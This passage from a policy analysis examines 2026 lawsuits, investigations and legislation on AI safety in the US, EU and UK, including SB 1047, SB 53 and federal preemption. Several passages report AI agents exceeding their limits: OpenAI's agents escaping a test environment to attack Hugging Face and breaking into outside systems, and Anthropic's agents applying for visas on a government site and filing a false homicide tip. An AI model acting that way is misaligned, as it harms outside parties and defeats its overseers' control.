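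OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models before Uthmeier filed the motion, which makes an order look less urgent. But the company ended the pause on 1 October, and a court order would have kept it from making that decision alone. Its spokesperson told Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". That position serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue.

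### How a claim about children can lead to audits

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and made it agreeable so that people would trust it and keep talking. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

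Kentucky had sued Character.AI in January over similar claims. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state cited the suicides of two children, aged 13 and 14, and sought an injunction, fines and the company's profits. Families have also sued. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and asked for remedies that included quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

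A deception claim can lead to testing because customers who hear that a product is safe assume the company has evidence. The FTC has long treated an objective claim without a reasonable basis as deceptive, and many state courts follow its interpretations. A state might therefore win by proving that OpenAI lacked good evidence of safety, even if nobody could say exactly how dangerous ChatGPT was. The judge could forbid further safety claims without reliable tests. Since a judge cannot keep checking a chatbot, an order or settlement may assign that job to an outside auditor, as FTC privacy settlements often have.

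Meta's social media settlement shows how much states can obtain through litigation. In August 2026, eight days into a trial, 52 attorneys general announced that the company would pay up to $17.1 billion, limit teenagers' use of its platforms and accept an independent auditor. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). California reached a similar result by statute about two weeks later, when Governor Newsom signed a law requiring outside child-safety audits for companion chatbots.

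However, an auditor checks only what the settlement covers. Someone hired to examine how ChatGPT treats teenagers would have no reason to test whether it can help build a biological weapon. A company can't avoid an unfairness claim by saying less about safety, but it can comply with an order against deception that way, so such orders could discourage developers from publishing test results.

Some of the October suits seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). None of the copyright or privacy cases described earlier sought a remedy so close to frontier-safety law. But researchers have no accepted way to demonstrate alignment, so a court that granted this demand literally would ban the development of these models indefinitely.

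### When the test itself is the harm

The Hugging Face attack had already drawn state officials' attention to OpenAI's testing. On 3 August, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), all Republicans, wrote to Altman demanding that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it controlled them, according to the Iowa Attorney General. They also told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

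California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, while assuring the public that it had strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

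A California appeals court has read nuisance law broadly, which helps Bonta. In 2017, it upheld an order that three companies pay to find and remove lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted a product they knew was hazardous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court read nuisance law more narrowly in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The Hugging Face attack may fit nuisance law better than the paint and opioid cases do, because OpenAI's own agents did the damage while the company was still running them.

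Four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days before Bonta. The plaintiffs in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The complaint opens with escaped agents, although Schattschneider's theory might lead us to expect child safety, the more popular cause, to dominate such an alliance. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under California's unfair competition law. A 2023 ruling by the state's Supreme Court may help the groups, because it allowed an organisation to count staff time spent responding to the disputed practice as such a loss.

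### Two readings of the FTC's investigation

On the day the eight states sued, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

This looks like ordinary preparation for a deception case, in which lawyers compare what a company told its customers with what it knew. The FTC also had factual grounds for concern at both companies. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had disclosed that its agents tried to apply for visas on a government website and submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia.

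The investigation may also be meant to pressure Anthropic. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic was already challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and had warned prospective investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which had recently announced an incident-reporting mandate in response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

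Anthropic's warning to investors is weak evidence of selective treatment, because companies list almost every imaginable risk in such filings. The testimony demands are better evidence, since OpenAI's incidents were at least as serious, but the FTC may yet question OpenAI's executives too. If both companies made similar promises and had similar failures, and only Anthropic faces a penalty, it will be hard to call the investigation neutral.

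This suspicion is hard to settle because broad business laws give officials the discretion both to respond to new dangers and to choose whom to pursue. In 2019, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into four carmakers that had agreed with California on stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the case without charges a few months later, but until then the companies had to defend themselves.

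### Why a joint pause can look like a cartel

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said he would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments, according to Lau and colleagues. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies' alleged agreement would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

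The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose two developers each charge $20 a month, and each plans to release a better model in spring because it would otherwise lose customers to the other. If they agree to wait until autumn, they restrict improvement the way an oil cartel restricts supply. Neither loses customers by waiting, and subscribers pay $20 a month for the older model for another six months. They get less for their money, much as if the price had risen.

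Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust claims. A professional society of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Regulators have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding over how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. An agreement to pause AI development might produce a safer product, whereas the carmakers avoided competing to make a cleaner one. But the engineers' case makes that distinction risky to rely on in an American court.

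The developers' simplest defence is that they never made an agreement. Companies may respond to the same danger in the same way, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest more than parallel conduct. The subscribers' strongest such fact is Altman's promise to match Anthropic, while Musk's and Hassabis's endorsements are much weaker. OpenAI also had its own reason to pause, because its agents had again broken into outside systems.

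If a court did find an agreement, the developers could argue that it improved their products. That defence would work better for a shared testing standard than for a joint delay. The subscribers would also have to prove how much better their chatbots would have been without the agreement, which is hard. Successful antitrust plaintiffs, however, receive three times their losses.

Companies may lobby together for regulation, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers do not object to this. Amodei had written that it would help if the government mediated talks between developers or "at least" enabled them. Informal encouragement would not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval did not protect oil companies. The Justice Department can state in a formal letter that it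 does not intend to sue, but customers could still do so. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection for voluntary agreements that the government supervises for national defence, and Congress could create an exemption for AI safety.

The subscribers do not object to a developer slowing down alone either. But in July, senior employees at several AI companies had signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If they are right, antitrust law allows the kind of pause that companies are least likely to make. A court order like the one Florida wants, or a statute, would avoid this problem because neither is an agreement between competitors.

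### General laws and a safety statute compared

| Law | What triggers it | What a court can order | Main gap on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | A deceptive or unfair practice | Fines, refunds and changes in conduct | Strongest on harm to customers |
| Public nuisance | A danger to the community | An end to the danger, or payment to repair it | States disagree about its reach |
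| Antitrust | An agreement that restrains competition | Triple damages and an end to the agreement | Cannot require a safety test |
| California's SB 53 | A large frontier developer breaks its reporting duties or safety framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Developers write their own frameworks |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | An imminent danger of killing or badly injuring over 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in losses | A block on the model | Acts only on extreme, imminent danger |

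A consumer lawsuit usually follows an injury, covers one company and leaves a judge to work out the technical details. A safety statute can set what every developer must test before anyone is hurt, and assign the checking to people who understand the tests. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October, outside evaluators on a Commerce Department register would examine frontier models and have three days to report any imminent risk.

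General laws can still be harsher than AI-specific ones. If a Florida court counted one wilful violation for each of a million users, the maximum fine would be $10 billion. A nuisance claim also doesn't require a fixed number of deaths or amount of damage. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, warned that Anthropic's draft could make it harder to block dangerous models than it is under current law. His warning is reasonable if a new statute replaces these older powers, but much weaker if it adds to them.

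### What the suits have produced before judgment

A complaint is good evidence of who is suing, on what legal theory and for what remedy, but not of whether the accusations are true or how often the harm occurs. Florida's lawyers, for example, write that AI chatbots including ChatGPT got about 45 per cent of questions about world events wrong. The European study they rely on found significant problems in 45 per cent of answers from four assistants, but in only 36 per cent of ChatGPT's, because Google's Gemini raised the average. The claims about escaped agents are more reliable because OpenAI has acknowledged the main incidents, though why it missed the warning signs is still disputed.

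The suits over ChatGPT have not yet imposed any duty to test a frontier model, but the FTC and Alabama have demanded records of dangerous behaviour during testing. Lawyers in the copyright cases had no reason to request such records. The public may not see them soon, because the FTC generally keeps investigation files confidential. A trial in California could make more information public.

The cases' effect on the pace of AI development is uncertain. OpenAI began its pause before Florida filed its motion, so the motion did not cause it, and the antitrust suit gives executives a reason to avoid discussing another pause with their rivals. The clearest political effect is on Republican attorneys general, who now have cases of their own to protect if Congress considers overriding state AI laws.

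## How other disputes changed laws on the most capable models

By the end of 2026, the European Union and California had laws specifically for frontier models, and the United Kingdom had been promising one for more than two years. In all three places, authors, actors or unions were pressing legislators over AI at the same time, and successive drafts show what happened to the safety provisions.

Successive drafts of a law show which duties legislators added, weakened or dropped, and when. They are much weaker evidence of why, because most bargaining happens in private. A clause that disappears between two versions might have upset a lobbyist, a budget committee or a government lawyer. Dates can rule out some explanations, such as the influence of an ally who first spoke up after the final vote, but they seldom leave only one.

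### Two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft classified AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing. Lawmakers later added the duties on general-purpose models and on copyright.

| Stage | Duties on severe risks from general-purpose AI | Duties on copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | None |
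| Council of national governments, December 2022 | Rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission would adapt later | None |
| European Parliament, June 2023 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Publish a summary of copyrighted training data (generative models only) |
| Final Act, 2024 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model (most capable models only) | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content (all general-purpose models) |

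A few months after ChatGPT drew attention to general-purpose models, the Parliament put its copyright duty and its broader duty on foreseeable risks in the same article, so the copyright duty did not displace an earlier one on safety.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating these models only through codes of conduct. Their plan threatened both the risk duties and the copyright duty, so AI safety researchers and creators' organisations each had reason to oppose it. Negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached that December. The creators may have helped, but the Parliament had already approved its text by 499 votes to 28, which gave it a strong reason to defend the rules.

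The final Act applies the risk duties only to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. It applies the copyright duties to every general-purpose model, including small and open ones. Each group of supporters got its own provision without giving up much for the other.

The summary of training data is the provision of the Act that comes closest to serving both groups. The Parliament's version covered only copyrighted data, but the final version covers all training content. This spares developers from working out which of billions of web pages are copyrighted and makes the summary more relevant to safety researchers.

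The summary is too general to help either group much. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks for broad categories of data and a list of the largest web domains a developer scraped. A novelist cannot look up a book in it, and a safety researcher might learn that a developer used a large archive of biology papers, but not which ones. Even so, Kochetkov considers the summary the only routine source of information for copyright owners. Regulators can learn more because the Act separately lets them demand confidential technical documentation, which covers where the data came from.

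### A Code of Practice in three chapters

The Act left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies must show that they are meeting their legal duties, and following the Code is simpler than showing this by other means. Independent experts wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, with comments from companies, campaigners and academics. One working group handled transparency and copyright and three others handled severe risks, so the two subjects competed little for the experts' time.

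The copyright text became weaker between the third draft and the final version, published in July 2025. Under the third draft, developers were to make reasonable efforts to check datasets they obtained from others, for example by finding out whether the supplier had respected copyright owners' refusals. The final version dropped this measure. Developers are still expected not to bypass paywalls, to obey machine-readable refusals, to reduce the risk that models reproduce protected works, and to give copyright owners a way to complain. Many creators' organisations said that the result fell short of the promises in the Act.

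The safety text became narrower too. The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final version requires developers to assess four specified risks and look for others. The four are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both chapters lost provisions, which fits general pressure from developers better than a trade between the two subjects, since we would expect a trade to strengthen one chapter as it weakened the other.

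The final Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies could sign them separately. The large developers' responses are a rough test of whether copyright reduced support for the safety chapter.

| Developer | Decision in summer 2025 | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all three chapters | None that stopped them |
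| Google | Signed all three chapters | Possible departures from EU copyright law, among others |
| xAI | Signed only safety and security | The copyright provisions were overreach |
| Meta | Signed nothing | Legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best evidence that combining the subjects could have driven signatories away. It supported the safety chapter but objected to the copyright one, so separating them probably secured a signature that a single document might well have lost.

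Copyright alone does not explain Meta's refusal to sign. Meta was fighting authors in court over its training data and had obvious reasons to dislike the copyright chapter, but it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. It must therefore have also objected to the safety chapter or to signing at all. No major Chinese developer signed either, and there is little public evidence of why.

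We therefore know of no company that appears to have declined to sign the safety chapter because of the copyright chapter. Whether Meta signed also mattered less than the public argument suggested, because it still has to comply with the Act.

### Britain's promised bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* notes that this plan was much narrower than the EU's. After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, repeated the aim but named no bill. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2024, Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, promised "targeted requirements" on developers that would build on their voluntary commitments (Clark, 2024).

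The government handled copyright separately. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Clark hinted in September at legislation on training, but then said the government was only holding round tables with those affected. In December, ministers opened a consultation on four options. Their preferred option would let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners had opted out.

Opponents of that plan tried to amend another bill rather than wait for one on AI. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, proposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mostly with data sharing and digital identity. Her main demand was that developers disclose the copyrighted works they had used. In May and June 2025, the Lords voted for versions of this requirement four times, each by a majority of more than 100, but the government used its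 majority in the House of Commons to reject them.

The two houses must agree on a bill's wording before it can become law. They settled on requiring the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report by 18 March 2026, as the law firm Wiggin explains. Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright* describes these as stepping stones towards reform, since the Act contained none of the new protections creators had wanted.

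As the standoff was ending, *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025) covered reports that ministers now planned a "comprehensive" AI bill instead of a narrow one on a handful of developers. The new bill would include copyright rules for AI companies but would not be ready until the following summer.

### What 88 per cent of the replies wanted

The consultation drew about 11,500 replies. *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), from DSIT, the technology department, reported the preferences of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form. Of these, 88 per cent wanted developers to be required to get a licence in all cases, and only 3 per cent backed the government's preferred opt-out. Another 7 per cent wanted no change, and 0.5 per cent wanted a broad exception without an opt-out.

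The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later also counted preferences in the 1,410 emailed replies. Support for licensing in all cases fell to 81 per cent and support for no change rose to 10 per cent, while support for the opt-out stayed at 3 per cent.

These figures measure how well creators organised rather than what the public thinks, because anyone could reply and nearly a third of the replies used templates that interested groups or individuals had circulated. The options also overlapped. British law already requires a licence for most commercial training, so many who chose "strengthen copyright" mainly wanted developers to disclose their training data to help owners enforce existing rights. The firmest conclusion is that very few respondents wanted a new exception.

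The result influenced the government, and in March 2026 ministers said the opt-out was no longer their preferred option. But they declined to introduce the rules most respondents wanted, citing a lack of consensus and evidence. They said they would work with industry on best practice for disclosure and watch what happened in other countries. They also decided against applying British copyright law to models trained abroad, partly because developers might respond by withholding those models from the United Kingdom. In *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports* (2026), Pinsent Masons interprets this as a shift from training models in Britain to adopting models trained elsewhere.

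The consultation's questions were about licences, transparency over training data, labels, digital replicas and the ownership of AI-generated works, and none of its four options would have required a developer to test a model. It therefore didn't show what people wanted from safety law.

### Whether copyright displaced the safety bill

The argument that copyright displaced safety law depends mainly on the decision to combine them in one bill, which could move only as fast as its most disputed part. Parliament had just been deadlocked over copyright for a month, and the official report on it was not due until March 2026. Two months after that report, the King's Speech included 37 bills, but IAPP (2026) found AI legislation "conspicuously absent". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* adds that the government announced no plans on AI and copyright either. Instead, the government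 proposed regulatory "sandboxes", which temporarily relax existing rules so that companies can test new products.

However, the delay to the AI bill began before the standoff between the Lords and the Commons. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. It had been expected before Christmas. By February the Lords had voted once for Kidron's proposals, but the repeated clashes with the Commons came three months later.

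The copyright dispute also took up less government time than the number of consultation responses suggests. The roughly 80 officials who read them came from the Intellectual Property Office, which would not have written rules on testing frontier models. Ministers' limited attention is a more plausible constraint, because the same technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was responsible for both subjects.

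After postponing copyright reform in March 2026, ministers could have returned to a narrow safety bill, but they did not. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that the copyright dispute displaced the bill. Kyle had moved to another department in September 2025, and Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026. These changes may explain some months of delay, but Burnham's government has had its own reasons for not legislating.

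One explanation is that Britain relies on foreign models. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December 2026 that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest ones (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Ministers cited the same fear in March when they declined to extend copyright law to models trained abroad. This explains why AI legislation and copyright both stalled without either displacing the other.

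The order of events also allows for the reverse, that the lack of an AI bill made the copyright standoff worse. If the government had introduced an AI bill in 2024, Kidron could have proposed her amendments to that bill instead. Ministers would then have faced the same argument over a bill they cared about more, and might have had another reason to delay it.

The copyright dispute probably lengthened the delay in 2025, when ministers linked the two subjects. But the dispute did not start the delay, and it is a poor explanation for why the delay has lasted.

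### Copyright as a reason not to legislate

At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that the country had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

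John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought this overstated the position. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other material risks a lawsuit from the owners but probably not a criminal charge. The argument is weaker still as a safety policy, because frontier developers train their models in other countries, and the government had decided six months earlier not to apply British copyright law to that training. A model trained in California can be offered in London even if no one has tested it for dangerous capabilities.

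Narayan's argument is a clear example of distortion, because he presented a law about permission to copy as a substitute for one about severe risks. The argument may have had little effect on the outcome, since the government was already reluctant to legislate. Four days after Breese's article, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but said no country could deal with the challenges alone.

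The most concrete British proposal uses another borrowed frame, cybersecurity. In October, ministers proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies, including foreign ones, and test their systems. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the government's discretion under the clause as very broad. Cybersecurity suits frontier models better than copyright does, because it already involves tests, incident reports and attacks on critical systems. But Reynolds's warning applies here too, since companies could also withhold models to avoid inspections.

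*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the United Kingdom had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no guaranteed access to models before release. The committee identified ten gaps that a full safety law would need to fill, none of them about copyright. They include the lack of independent checks of safety claims, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt deployment.

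On 30 November, Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also favoured transparency and independent verification. But Khan (2026) notes in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that the government had still not committed to new laws.

### SB 1047's late allies

SB 1047, a California safety bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, reached the governor's desk with unusually varied support. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

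The bill's official sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and economic power. Other supporters included the National Organization for Women, SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk, whose own company would have had to comply. More than 100 actors, directors and other entertainers signed an open letter to the governor supporting the bill.

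Most of the bill's important changes came in August 2024. Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying to it. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. These changes responded mainly to developers, including Anthropic, and to defenders of open models. None of them addressed the particular concerns of actors or women's groups.

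Most of the unlikely allies backed SB 1047 too late to influence its text. Musk announced his support on 26 August, days before the final votes. SAG-AFTRA's letter and the entertainers' letter came in September, after the legislature had finished with the bill, so they could not have won it votes there either. The bill did not need Hollywood's help for a majority, since the state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May.

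Economic Security California Action may be an exception, since it was involved early. SB 1047 included CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that would give researchers and smaller companies an alternative to the largest firms' data centres. This matches the group's interest in spreading economic power, but a draft doesn't show who asked for the provision.

The late allies were trying to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom, but he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill imposed strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was being used in a high-risk setting.

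Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two laws on digital replicas at the headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which had wanted both. One limits contracts that let a studio replace a performer's work with a replica, and the other restricts replicas of dead performers. There is no evidence that the union dropped its support for SB 1047 in exchange, but Newsom could meet its main demand without signing that frontier-safety bill, so the union had limited leverage over the bill.

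### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on frontier models. In June 2025, they recommended transparency, incident reports and ways to verify developers' claims. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had started that January with only CalCompute and whistleblower protections. In July, he added requirements that developers publish safety information and report incidents. Newsom signed the final version in September.

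| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
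| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

The provisions that survived are mostly those that required the least of developers or benefited another group. Whistleblower protection appeals to unions and civil-liberties groups as well as people worried about severe risks, and CalCompute appeals to universities. This fits the earlier prediction that clauses with several uses last longer. But these provisions also required little of developers, so it is impossible to tell from the drafts which explanation is right.

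The July version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, four years later than SB 1047 would have. Wiener removed the requirement in early September, and Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later. The sequence suggests that dropping audits made the bill easier for developers to accept, though Anthropic may have been ready to support it anyway.

The legislature passed both bills, but Newsom vetoed the stronger one and signed SB 53. The narrower text, the academics' report and a leading developer's support each explain his signature better than the actors' campaign, which had been louder for the bill he vetoed. SB 53 has since survived attempts in Congress to override it.

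### Auditors before audits

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

According to Xinhua, California's new AI laws regulate who may conduct an audit and how, and define a covered audit as one needed to comply with state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) likewise calls them a framework for organisations that "can assess" AI systems. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* makes them sound stronger than they are. Since SB 53 requires no outside audit, a frontier developer can apparently comply with all three laws without hiring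 an auditor.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but it supported both 2026 bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Its change of position may reflect the many incidents involving its models that summer. The 2026 bills were also easier to support because they gave developers few new duties. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the bills because it feared that separate California standards would add to a patchwork of rules.

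Yandle's theory would suggest a different beneficiary, the auditors, because a register that excludes everyone else protects registered firms from competition. But such a register can also keep out unqualified auditors.

Other disputes did not push aside laws on the most capable models. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 813 and the No Robo Bosses Act, and the legislature passed both in the same session. According to Lau and colleagues, Newsom also signed 13 child online safety bills and seven on data centres that month. California's constitution limits each statute to one subject, which makes it hard to combine safety testing and actors' likenesses in one bill. Allies can trade support across bills, but opponents cannot easily defeat a safety bill by adding unrelated demands to it, as they might in Congress.

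SB 1119, one of the child-safety laws, may do more for AI auditing than SB 53 does. The outside audits it requires for companion chatbots would plausibly count as covered audits under AB 1405, so they could provide the first steady work for registered auditors. If legislators later restore the annual audits that SB 1047 would have required of frontier developers, California would already have a register and working auditors, though the auditors would still have to learn to test for much more severe risks.

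## Votes and bargains over federal override of state AI laws

Congress could preempt much of California's AI regulation with a single clause. Technology companies and the White House have sought one since 2025, and after each failure supporters have had to offer more in return. This makes preemption the best-documented case of issue linkage in AI policy.

### How a ten-year ban reached the Senate

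In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes and therefore some support from the minority party.

The Senate does not allow unrelated policy in budget bills, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of its Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. According to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, his original plan would have denied states that regulated AI access to a $42 billion broadband fund. Cruz later limited the penalty to a new $500 million AI fund. The office of Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording still put the broadband fund at risk.

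The condition gave rural states a reason to object that had little to do with AI. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican opponents disliked the threat to popular internet grants and thought their own states had valuable AI laws. Cruz's home state, Texas, enacted an AI law that June, while he was promoting the ban.

On 29 June, Cruz agreed to a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and Blackburn had spent years promoting the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have argued that any law requiring it to redesign a chatbot for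 teenagers imposed such a burden. Cantwell called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to delete the ban. Shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1, and Cruz himself voted for it. The Senate then passed the rest of the budget bill by 51 to 50, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

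### Who moved which senators

The 99–1 vote probably understates support for the ban. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to delete it. Blackburn and Susan Collins sponsored the amendment, and Josh Hawley had publicly opposed the ban, so one more Republican was enough. The outcome may therefore have depended on persuading only a handful of senators. Once the ban looked likely to fail, its other supporters had little reason to defend an unpopular position.

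Blackburn's reasons are the best documented. She said Congress could not block state protections until it had passed laws such as KOSA and an online privacy framework, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. Her statement is consistent with pressure from child-safety groups and Nashville's music industry. But she had supported the compromise a day earlier, when Congress had not passed those laws either, so her statement does not explain why she changed her mind.

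State officials are the most plausible influence on other Republicans. More than 260 state lawmakers and 40 attorneys general opposed the ban, and a few days before the vote, 17 Republican governors asked Congress to remove it. Governors and senators of the same party depend on many of the same voters and donors. The letters show that senators had heard the objections, but they don't show that anyone changed their vote as a result.

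Other explanations come from interested parties. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credited a "massive coalition" that included its own members. Cruz blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* notes that he omitted the many Republican state officials who had opposed him. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported a more practical reason: some conservatives were uncomfortable voting for the budget bill with the ban in it. If so, even senators who liked the ban had reason to delete it, because it endangered tax cuts they wanted more.

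There is little sign that concern about catastrophic risk motivated anyone. After the vote, Cantwell cited state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles as good examples. Yet within six months, California and New York both enacted frontier-safety laws that the ban would have discouraged or blocked. The vote is the clearest case so far of people with other concerns protecting safety laws.

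### Pressure without a statute

Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but Republicans dropped it in early December 2025. In testimony to a House committee, J. B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen described this attempt, the earlier ban and a leaked draft executive order as a single strategy (Branch (2025), in *From Principles to Policy*). Branch opposes preemption, but the order of events supports his account.

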